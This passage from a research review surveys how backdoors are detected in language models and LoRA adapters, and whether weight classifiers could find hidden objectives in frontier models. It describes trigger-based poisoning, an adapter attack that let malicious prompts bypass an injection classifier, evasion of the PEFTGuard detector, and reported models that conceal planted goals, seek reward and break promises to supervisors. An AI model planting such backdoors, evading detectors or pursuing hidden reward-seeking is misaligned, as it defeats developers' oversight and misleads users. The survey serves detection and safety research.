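MNTD's text queries are tuned embeddings, the numbers that stand for words inside the model, so they don't have to correspond to any real text. That is fine for a query, which only has to draw different outputs from clean and trojaned models. Trigger inversion has to end with something an attacker could type. PICCOLO and DBS therefore search over mixtures of real words, as Zeng, Chen and colleagues explain in *CLIBE* (2024). In DBS, every word $w$ has an adjustable score $\theta_w$ and an embedding $e_w$, and the model receives a weighted average of the embeddings:

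$$\sum_w p_w e_w, \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{\theta_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{\theta_v/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread across words. If two words score 1 and 0, the first gets 73% of the weight at $\tau = 1$ and 99% at $\tau = 0.2$. DBS changes the temperature as it runs to guide the search from a blend of words towards a single word.

Open-ended outputs also make the input to MNTD's meta-classifier very large. Recording all of Llama 2's next-token scores for ten queries would produce 320,000 numbers. *PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) instead recorded the last layer's hidden state, the much shorter list of numbers from which the model calculates those scores. This version of MNTD was right 88% of the time on RoBERTa models that classified film reviews, with an AUC of 0.94, but only 51% of the time on Llama 2 models that followed instructions, with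 an AUC of 0.51. The two tests differed in model size, task and trigger, so it isn't clear which of these caused the failure.

Sun and colleagues also tested AttenTD, which tries a set of neutral candidate words and looks for unusual attention patterns. Its AUC on the film-review models was 0.61. They suggest it performed poorly because the trigger was a whole sentence, while AttenTD's candidates were single words.

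Reese and colleagues describe TABDet, a detector intended to work across several language tasks. It runs each model on inputs with triggers and reduces the final scores to a fixed number of quantiles. For example, keeping only the minimum, median and maximum would reduce (1, 4, 9) to (1, 4, 9) and (0, 1, 2, 6, 8) to (0, 2, 8). One meta-classifier can then classify models with different numbers of outputs. But TABDet was designed for triggers that an attacker inserts into the text, and some triggers have no fixed wording.

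### Triggers without fixed wording

A trigger can be a sentence structure, such as an opening subordinate clause. An attacker can activate this trigger by rewriting "I left when it rained" as "When it rained, I left", and can do the same to a sentence about anything else, so triggered sentences have no particular words in common. Trigger inversion may still find words that change the model's answers on a few chosen sentences, but Zeng and colleagues calculate that a random choice of sentences gives an 80% success rate less than 5% of the time.

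Their detector, CLIBE, changes the model's weights instead of its input. They expect the neurons behind a trojan to be inactive on ordinary text, but a suitable small change to the weights might activate them. The method has four steps:

1. For each pair of a source label and a target label, collect reference texts that the suspect model confidently gives the source label.
2. Using only a few of these texts, tune a small change to the attention weights until the model gives them the target label.
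3. Run the changed model on the remaining texts and record the difference between the two labels' scores on each.
4. Calculate the entropy of these differences. If it is below a threshold, classify the model as trojaned.

Low entropy means the change had much the same effect on every text, as it should if it activated a trojan. In a clean model, a change tuned on a few texts should work less consistently on others.

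Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on four classification tasks with three kinds of trigger, including style and sentence structure. Its average AUC was above 0.95. The method needs suitable reference texts, but ones written by ChatGPT also worked. They also scanned 49 popular models on Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a trojan of this kind.

CLIBE is useful when there are few models to train a meta-classifier on, because it doesn't need one, though it does need candidate target labels to try. Zeng and colleagues extended it to GPT-Neo-1.3B, a text generator that they had modified to write toxic text. However, a defender who looks for toxicity may miss a trojan that makes a model write insecure code.

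### TrojAI's larger models

Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge. They write that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for these models because there are so many possible inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, are so subtle.

This seems at odds with the April 2024 round, in which four teams had a perfect AUC. The trojans in that round were unusually rigid, though. One of SRI's methods looked for memorised text. It split a passage into a beginning $x$ and a continuation $y$ and calculated

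$$MS(x,y) = P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

The fraction is how many times more likely the continuation becomes after that beginning. If a continuation normally has a probability of one in a million but the model gives it 50% after a certain phrase, the fraction is 500,000. The method had an AUC of 1.00 in the round, but it assumes that the model has memorised a rare trigger together with its response. It would find little evidence of a trojan that responds to a topic in varied words.

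TrojAI's analysts also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier of the model's internal activity, on each layer of these models to distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. The best layer's probe had an average AUC of 0.998 when the attacker had trained the response to follow the trigger immediately, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. For most trojans, the probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The models therefore contain clear traces of their trojans, at least while a trigger is present, but training the probes required examples of the trigger.

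All this evidence comes from fairly small language models. They averaged about six billion parameters in the April 2024 round, and none had more than nine billion.

Fields and colleagues found a row of unusually large weights in the final layer of trojaned image classifiers. This sign is unlikely to help detect trojans in language models, because their final features can be negative. A language model's final layer also has a row for every token instead of one for each class, so a trojan that produces a whole sentence might change many rows slightly. An attacker may also leave the final layer unchanged, as most of the attacks on adapters do.

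### Why adapters are easier to compare

A LoRA adapter changes selected weight matrices of a base model without storing a full new copy of them. If $W_0$ is one of the original matrices, the model uses

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

$B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times k$ matrix, where the rank $r$ is small. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full update would have $4{,}096^2 \approx 16.8$ million parameters. With a rank of 16, the two matrices together have $16\times(4{,}096+4{,}096) = 131{,}072$ parameters, or 128 times fewer.

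An adapter of this kind for two matrices in each of 32 layers has about 8.4 million parameters and takes up 17 MB, compared with roughly 14 GB for a full seven-billion-parameter model. This small size makes it practical for a defender to create and store a large reference population. Sun and colleagues built one with 13,300 adapters. It also helps attackers, who can upload a trojaned adapter for a trustworthy base model.

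Adapters for the same base model share its order of neurons, but different pairs of matrices can still represent the same adapter. For example, doubling every number in $B$ and halving every number in $A$ leaves their product unchanged. Detectors avoid this problem by multiplying the matrices and analysing the product, $\Delta W$.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, start from the idea that a trojan is a simple rule, which should produce one unusually strong direction in the update. The current version of their detector works as follows:

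1. Take the updates to the query, key, value and output matrices in layer 21. These four matrices control which earlier tokens the model attends to and what information it takes from them.
2. Multiply $B$ by $A$ for each matrix and calculate the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of the product. With a rank of 16, at most 16 of them are above zero.
3. Calculate five statistics for each matrix: the largest singular value, the Frobenius norm, the energy concentration $\sigma_1/\sum_i\sigma_i$, the spectral entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$ with $p_i = \sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, and the kurtosis of the entries.
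4. Put the resulting 20 numbers on a common scale, using labelled adapters for the same base model.
5. Give them to a logistic regression, and flag the adapter if its score is above a threshold.

The table shows how one strong direction affects the statistics, for two invented updates with only four singular values each. (The singular values alone don't determine the kurtosis.)

| | Clean | Trojaned |
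|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 8, 2, 2, 1 |
| Largest singular value | 3 | 8 |
| Frobenius norm | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| Energy concentration | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Spectral entropy | 1.32 | 1.07 |

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained separate detectors for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each on 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters, and tested each on another 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters. The trojans had two kinds of trigger, rare tokens and particular phrases or contexts. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly, but with only 50 clean test adapters per model family, the true false-alarm rate for a family could still be as high as about 6%.

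The first version, from February 2026, added the four updates together and calculated only five statistics. On Llama-3.2-3B it correctly classified 49 of 50 clean adapters and 48 of 50 trojaned ones. Its appendix gives inconsistent figures for one trojaned adapter. The largest singular value is 8.5 and accounts for 92% of the sum of the singular values, so that sum is about 9.2. The Frobenius norm can't exceed the sum, but it is listed as 12.3. This doesn't affect the later results, which come from a different set of features.

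The choice of layer mattered more than the rank. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines four measures of how well clean and trojaned adapters separate, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07. At layer 21, changing the rank to 8 lowered the score to 0.61, and changing it to 32 lowered it to 0.75.

### A perfect statistic that stopped working

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested how well adapter detectors transfer between models. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier of prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override a language model's instructions. The trojan made the classifier label a malicious prompt harmless if the prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents that include internet standards.) Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to work every time, and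 accuracy on clean prompts stayed at about 96%.

Lelle's best weight statistic first measures the size of each update as

$$\frac{\|BA\|_F}{\sqrt{\text{inputs}\times\text{outputs}}}$$

and then takes the standard deviation over all 196 updates in the adapter. It is larger when training has changed some matrices much more than others. The statistic perfectly separated 4 clean adapters from 30 trojaned ones, and calculating it took less than a second. Lelle repeated the test with other ranks and with the 7B version of Qwen. The ranges are in units of $10^{-5}$:

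| Model | Rank | Clean / trojaned adapters | Clean range | Trojaned range | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 8 | 3 / 3 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16 | 4 / 30 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 32 | 3 / 3 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 7B | 16 | 4 / 19 | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 |

A threshold of 10.52, just high enough to pass every clean rank-16 adapter, would pass every adapter at rank 8 and flag every adapter at rank 32. A defender can fix this by reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank. But even at rank 16, the gap between the clean and trojaned adapters was only 0.10, while the four clean adapters ranged over 0.28, so a few more clean adapters might have closed the gap.

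No threshold would have worked well on the 7B model, and none of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried reached an AUC above 0.70. Poisoning raised the statistic by about four times its standard deviation among clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but by only a quarter of the standard deviation on the 7B model. On the 7B model, the random seed used in training therefore affected the statistic more than the presence of a trojan did.

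On Llama 3.2 1B, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three trojaned ones. This is weak evidence because six adapters can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so a statistic unrelated to trojans has a 10% chance of separating the groups perfectly in one direction or the other. Out of 19 such statistics, about two would do so by chance.

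Lelle's results also cast doubt on the idea that a trojan appears as one strong direction. On the 1.5B model, the sizes of the updates separated the adapters almost perfectly, but most measures of singular value concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. The two studies may have measured different things, since Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used one layer and Lelle averaged over all of them.

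Their adapters may also have stored trojans in different places. Lelle trained the attention matrices and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and poisoning enlarged the feed-forward updates more than the attention updates. Lelle then ran a trojaned adapter while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean one. Replacing the outputs of one feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers reduced the attack success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing those of the attention value matrix never brought it below 47%. Lelle compared only two adapters in this test, but the results suggest that a detector that examines only attention updates could miss much of the evidence.

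### Testing the adapter's behaviour

Lelle also tried a much simpler approach of putting various phrases in front of malicious prompts and counting how often the adapter called the result harmless. If $r_p$ is the success rate of phrase $p$, the main score is

$$\max_p r_p - \text{average of } r_p$$

Suppose one of 20 phrases works 60% of the time and the rest never work. The average is 3%, so the score is 0.57. A clean adapter's score should be close to zero because no phrase should have much effect.

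With a threshold of 0.025 from the 1.5B model, this test correctly classified all seven adapters tried on the 7B model and all four on Llama. Only two of these 11 adapters were clean, too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably. In a later experiment with a different trigger, a clean adapter scored 0.031, which would have been a false alarm at the same threshold.

The behavioural test transferred between models partly because the trojans responded to more than the exact trigger. On Qwen 1.5B, almost any reference to an RFC activated the trojan. On Llama, the same training data produced a trojan that responded to the opening letters "per", and "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" activated it at least 85% of the time. A defender therefore needs to guess only a phrase close enough to the trigger.

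When Lelle removed every RFC phrase from the test, the score still detected 25 of the 30 trojaned adapters on Qwen 1.5B with no false alarms. It failed when the trigger was "system override authorized by admin token A7X" and none of the test phrases resembled it. The three trojaned adapters then scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one scored 0.029.

The test also relies on the defender knowing what the trojan is likely to do. An attacker who targets a prompt-injection filter presumably wants malicious prompts to pass. With a general-purpose assistant, the defender would have to decide which of its many possible answers count as suspicious.

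### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

PEFTGuard classifies adapters from their full weight updates rather than from summary statistics. For Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues stack the query and value updates from all 32 layers into an array of 64×4,096×4,096 numbers, more than a billion in total. A convolutional layer shrinks the array, and a small neural network classifies the result. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% in the main tests, which covered seven base models and several datasets and used a separate classifier for each setting. In one setting, 100 training adapters were enough to reach 97% accuracy.

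A PEFTGuard classifier trained only on rank-256 adapters was also at least 96% accurate on every other rank from 8 to 2,048. It transferred between ranks much better than Lelle's fixed threshold, perhaps because it can use the pattern of an update as well as its size.

New attacks were harder. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on one type of trojan in news classifiers and tested it on the others. The table gives accuracy, followed by AUC:

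| Trigger in testing | Trained on a fixed sentence | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on biblical style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 98% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.67 | 61% / 0.85 | 50% / 0.72 |
| Rare words | 54% / 0.85 | 100% / 1.00 | 57% / 0.83 | 50% / 0.80 |
| Sentence structure | 54% / 0.89 | 50% / 0.72 | 99% / 1.00 | 50% / 0.85 |
| Biblical style | 64% / 0.97 | 50% / 0.66 | 95% / 0.99 | 100% / 1.00 |

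Only one of the 12 transfers to a new attack had an accuracy above 64%. The AUCs were clearly better than chance, so the low accuracy was partly due to a badly placed threshold.

When Sun and colleagues trained on three types of trojan and tested on the fourth, accuracy rose to 90–95%. They also changed the training loss and averaged the weights of three classifiers, so the improvement may not come only from the wider range of attacks. Still, these are the best results on unseen attacks among the adapter studies, and they support using a varied reference population.

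PEFTGuard is less secure against an attacker who can train a copy of it. Sun and colleagues simulated such an attack by making small changes to trojaned adapters until the copy classified them as clean. In one setting, 65% of the altered adapters evaded PEFTGuard, their accuracy on clean text was still 97%, and the triggers still worked 79% of the time on average. Some of their results, including these, contradict their conclusion that evasion badly damages the adapter.

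### Trojans or traces of training

The perfect scores on adapters might come from training differences between the clean and trojaned adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained the clean adapters on eight datasets, including mathematics problems, computer code and general instructions, but they don't say which clean data they used for the trojaned ones. If they used only some of the eight datasets, the detector could have learned to recognise the subject matter rather than the trojan.

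The Llama adapters provide some direct evidence that trojans affect the weights. Researchers calculated which tokens the strongest direction of one attention update would promote, and looked for words such as "HACKED", the trojan's output. None appeared among the top 20 for clean adapters. In the trojaned adapters, the first such word ranked about fifth on average when 5% of the training data was poisoned. When only 1% was poisoned, such words were usually missing from the top 20, so the detector must have used some other difference to identify those adapters.

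In Lelle's experiments, the weight statistic rose even when the trojan didn't work. Each figure in the table comes from a single Qwen 1.5B adapter, except the figures for 20 poisoned examples, which are averages over several adapters. The highest value for a clean adapter was 10.52.

| Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | Weight statistic ($\times10^{-5}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 10.60 |
| 5 | 0% | 11.01 |
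| 10 | 2% | 11.13 |
| 20 | 73% | 10.85 |
| 50 | 100% | 11.33 |

Training on 10 poisoned examples raised the statistic more than training on 20 usually did, yet the trigger worked no better than on a clean adapter. The statistic seems to respond to the poisoned data rather than to a working trojan. This may be because examples with wrong labels are hard to fit, so the weights have to change more. The number of training steps can't explain the increase, because Lelle trained every adapter for 200 steps.

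Detecting failed attacks could be useful, since someone who uploads an adapter with a broken trojan is probably untrustworthy. But an honest developer's data may also contain a few wrong labels. Lelle could test this by training clean adapters with the same number of randomly mislabelled examples and no trigger. If their statistics rose too, the detector would be finding label errors.

Sun and colleagues' comparison is better matched, because they sampled the data for clean and trojaned adapters from the same datasets. But one of their results is hard to explain as trojan detection. They trained PEFTGuard on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. The AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter had a higher trojan score than every trojaned one. Clean and trojaned adapters clearly still differed, but the feature that indicated a trojan in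 LoRA adapters indicated a clean adapter in AdaLoRA.

Changes in training settings could have similar effects. Yan and colleagues had already found that training intensity alone could defeat a weight classifier, but Lelle kept the learning rate and training length fixed. A stronger test would vary these settings across clean and trojaned adapters, and include clean adapters from developers who did not help build the detector.

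## Could weight classifiers find hidden objectives in frontier models?

A hidden objective is a goal a model pursues that its developers did not intend and that does not show in its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever its programs pass automatic tests. The assistant might learn to write programs that do what the user wants, or it might learn to write whatever passes the tests. While the tests are good, the two possible assistants write much the same programs, and they differ only when a bad program would pass.

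Nobody planted this objective, and it may have no trigger, because it can influence every answer slightly. It also has no fixed output, since an assistant whose objective is to pass tests might cheat on one task and work honestly on the next. Trigger inversion would therefore have nothing to search for. A weight classifier needs only labelled examples. It never runs the model, so the model can't detect the test and behave well in response. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues give a similar reason for screening adapters by their weights.

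The case for using weight classifiers on frontier models, the most capable ones, rests on five premises:

1. A hidden objective leaves a trace in the weights that is similar from one model to the next.
2. Developers can make enough labelled examples to learn that trace.
3. The trace in deliberately made examples matches the trace of objectives that arise in ordinary training.
4. The model's training does not work against the detector.
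5. False alarms are rare enough, or cheap enough, to tolerate.

### Models with planted goals

Researchers can't yet collect many models with known natural objectives, so they plant goals themselves. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained language models whose deceptive behaviour persisted through safety training. Those models had triggers, so they were trojaned in the usual sense. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, came closer to the problem here by training a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal that objective. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*.

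Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger collection of models from Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They taught each behaviour in two ways, once with 6,000 conversations (half of them showing the behaviour) and once with 40,000 documents describing it. They then made two versions of each resulting model, using a different kind of further training for each to stop it from confessing, which gave $14\times2\times2=56$ models.

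Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, acted as the investigator and questioned each of them 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The table shows some of the results.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
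| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus summaries from an automatic auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changing the model's activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a second model wrote many different prompts for the investigator. Without this help, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that examine the model's internal activity helped only sometimes. On models taught from documents and given the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. None of the tools classified the weights or compared them with the original Llama model, so *AuditBench* doesn't show how well weight analysis would do. Some ways of simply questioning the model were fairly effective, and a weight classifier would have to compete with them.

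### Reading what fine-tuning taught a model

There is good evidence that fine-tuning leaves readable traces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the activity of the middle layer:

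$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j}-h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\big)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of numbers that describes token $j$ of text $i$ inside the model, and $N$ is 10,000. They then translated $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembled, and added it to the model's activity to exaggerate whatever fine-tuning had changed. One of their models had picked up a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The words recovered from this model included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although the texts had nothing to do with cats.

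Minder and colleagues gave this information to a GPT-5 agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. With only five questions to the models, the agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The method runs the model, so it isn't strictly weight analysis, but the differences in activity come from differences in the weights.

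Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, came closer to a meta-classifier. They made 4,760 LoRA adapters, each of which made a model refer to one topic, such as basketball, when the prompt began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of these to train another adapter that, when added to an altered model, makes it answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" On the 100 remaining topics, the answers for Qwen3-4B scored 4.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 without this adapter. The score was still 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

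This result didn't carry over to another kind of training. Goel and colleagues also made adapters from news stories and trained a second reader to recover the headlines. That reader scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. Each reader was almost useless on the other kind of adapter, with the topic reader scoring only 1.25 on news adapters and the news reader only 1.22 on topic adapters. Both kinds of training left a regular trace, but a hidden objective such as pleasing a grader may leave a different one.

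The method also got none of the secret codes right out of 100 for any of the five models tested. Goel and colleagues suggest that finding a trigger may be harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. They compare the trigger to a password that a program stores only in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see what it does after receiving the password, but not what the password is. If they are right, searching for an objective that has no trigger avoids the hardest part of the task.

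Results from autumn 2026 are consistent with this. *Imprint Reader* (2026) trained one model to describe in words changes to its own weights, whether they added new facts or new behaviour. The model could describe changes it had not seen in training, but not yet reliably.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave frontier models the weights of small language models as plain text and asked them to find a poisoned one without running any code. OpenAI's Astra found a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs. When the poison came from later fine-tuning, Astra found it in seven of ten. Random guessing between two models would do at least that well about 17% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence. Astra also usually couldn't tell what the poisoned model did. For the fine-tuned one, it mostly pointed to the weights for the token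 that ends a text and concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

Weight differences are also easy to overinterpret. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) examined adapters for ALFWorld, a text game, by translating the strongest directions of each update into words. For every adapter, most of the game's command words ranked first in some layer and direction, so finding one revealed little about a particular adapter. The paper also describes an adapter trained to win games while following a rule. With only its attention updates, it won 77% of games but followed the rule in 7%. With only its feed-forward updates, both figures were 92%. As with Lelle's trojaned adapters, a detector that examined only attention updates might have missed this adapter.

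### With and without an earlier checkpoint

Most of these methods compare a model with an earlier version of itself. This is easier than judging a model alone because subtraction removes everything the two versions share. For example, suppose the original weights form a vector of length 100. Fine-tuning adds a harmless change of length 1 and, at right angles to it, a change of length 0.5 that encodes an objective. The second change is only about 0.5% as long as the full weight vector, but 45% as long as the total change. Huster and colleagues' weight classifier also benefited from this kind of subtraction on fine-tuned networks.

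The advantage shrinks when training changes many other things. If the harmless change has length 10, the change from the same objective is only 5% as long as the total. A frontier model's training teaches it mathematics, programming, politeness and much else, so most of the difference between two of its checkpoints may be unrelated to any hidden objective.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, tested both situations. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and found the 20 strongest output directions of the difference in each of two matrices per layer. They flagged any text that produced unusually high or low activity along one of these directions. On models with trojans that switch off safety training, the method flagged at least 93% of triggered conversations in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth. It flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary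 conversations. When they used the directions of the final weights, without subtracting a base model, detection ranged from perfect to near random, depending on the model.

The method flags texts rather than whole models, so it needs a text that sets off the behaviour. Its results still suggest that the strongest changes to the weights often correspond to what fine-tuning taught, and that these changes are much harder to find without the model from before fine-tuning.

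An outside auditor may receive only the final model. The teams in Marks and colleagues' experiment also lacked the original model, as Goel and colleagues point out, but most succeeded by other means. An earlier version of the model can sometimes substitute for the original. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their fine-tuned chat models with the version from before chat training, their agent did about as well as it had with the original chat models.

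An auditor with no earlier version of the suspect model could distill student models from it and use them as a reference. Reese and colleagues call this one of TrojAI's most successful methods for cases with little reference data. But an objective that influences all the suspect's answers might pass to the students, unlike an inactive trojan.

The developer of a frontier model usually has many earlier checkpoints. The difficulty is knowing which of them, if any, came before the objective.

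### A tendency that grew during training

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied four checkpoints from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The paper examined how reward-seeking each checkpoint was, meaning how far it did what it believed its grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

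They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then got a task that it could complete only with a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
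|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, averaged over 14 tests. The grader's influence grew during training when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the others.

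This is better evidence about natural objectives than any planted goal, because nobody trained o3 to seek reward. But it comes from a single run, and the trend was weaker on some tests. The fine-tuning might also have changed more than the models' beliefs, although Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations and found none that fitted.

They measured behaviour and didn't look for the tendency in the weights, but their results show two problems for anyone who does. Reward-seeking is a matter of degree, so labelling a model "clean" or "hidden objective" would need an arbitrary cut-off. The early checkpoint also had a gap of 16 points, so it isn't a clean reference. Subtracting its weights from the late checkpoint's would show how the tendency grew, mixed with everything else the model learned in between.

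Some evidence suggests that reward-seeking leaves a regular trace inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents easily cheated tasks differently from other tasks, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. These traces were in the model's activations, so it is not yet known whether a classifier could find them in the weights alone.

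### Making enough labelled examples

Producing many examples is probably not the main obstacle. Goel and colleagues made thousands of small adapters. For their tests of coding style, Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 versions of each o3 checkpoint, 144 in all, changing all the weights instead of training adapters. A few hundred examples per base model were enough for some adapter detectors.

Variety is harder to achieve. The 56 *AuditBench* models contain only 14 behaviours, and four models that all flatter the user aren't four independent examples. A fair test would train the classifier on 13 behaviours and check whether it recognises models with the 14th. Even that would test only how well it transfers between behaviours from the same training recipe.

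The clean examples are also a problem. All the *AuditBench* models learned to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, so a classifier that compared them with ordinary Llama models could succeed by detecting this role alone. As clean examples, researchers would need to train more models to play PRISM-4 with harmless habits, using the same amount of data and the same training not to confess.

Nobody can be sure that a frontier model is free of natural objectives. If most current models seek reward to some extent and researchers label them clean, a classifier trained on those labels will learn to treat reward-seeking as normal. Højmark and colleagues' method could supply better labels by measuring each model's behaviour, but those labels would contain the method's mistakes.

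### Planted and natural objectives

The premise that planted objectives resemble natural ones has the weakest support. Minder and colleagues think the traces they found come from overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning slightly towards cakes, even when the text is about something else. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned models' activity along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's activity. The fine-tuned models then did worse on the fine-tuning data and, in two of three cases, better on ordinary text.

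Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at one ordinary text for every ten documents. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 for any model. Some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained models as realistic stand-ins, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem may make their models unusually easy to audit.

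Zhong and Raghunathan's results are more encouraging. They applied their method to three widely used, broadly trained chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the texts that produced the most extreme activity. For Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one or two for OLMo and Llama. When tested, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the other two. Broad training can therefore leave readable traces in the weights, but it doesn't always. Political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data they sampled, yet none of OLMo's directions concerned politics. Frequent emoji use is also visible in a model's answers, while a hidden objective by definition is not.

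Researchers could make more realistic examples by rewarding a model and letting an objective develop, instead of showing it what to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this by rewarding two models for passing coding tests that they could tamper with. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far the grader's preferences changed the models' coding style. The average effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Similar training produced very different amounts of reward-seeking. A classifier would need many such runs to learn what they have in common, and each costs more than fine-tuning a model on a fixed set of documents.

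### When training works against the detector

A company that audits its own model usually isn't trying to fool the detector, so the impossibility results about malicious suppliers matter less here. But the company can weaken the detector by acting on its results. Suppose half of the company's training runs produce a hidden objective, and the detector flags 80% of those models and no clean ones. If the company discards every flagged model, one in six of the remaining models has a hidden objective, and running the detector again won't help because it has already missed all of them. If the company then adjusts its training until more models pass, it may be selecting for objectives that the detector misses.

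Training for other purposes can also make detection harder. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, without trying to hide anything from tools that examine internal activity. Yet after the stronger version of this training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with those tools than with ordinary chat. Reese and colleagues write that compressing a model, by removing weights or storing them less precisely, can also hide a trojan's trace or imitate one. Developers often compress large models to make them cheaper to run, so an auditor would do better to examine the uncompressed weights.

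Weight analysis has an advantage over questioning because a model that suspects a test can change its answers but not its weights. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 sided with the user over the grader because it treated the conflict between their preferences as a test.

### How costly a false alarm would be

A frontier developer may have only a handful of models to check each year, so it can investigate each alarm thoroughly. It can accept many false alarms if a flag leads only to more questioning, but even a few would be expensive if each flag stopped a release. When hidden objectives are rare, most flags will be false.

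The false-alarm rate would also be hard to measure. The *AuditBench* success rates don't help, because every model had a planted behaviour and the investigator knew there was something to find. The investigator also wasted time on false leads, because models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

A description of the suspected objective would help an investigator more than a weight classifier's score. When one of the tools in *AuditBench* pointed to features related to AI regulation, the investigator knew to ask about laws, and it succeeded on one model in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1.

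### Whether the approach will scale

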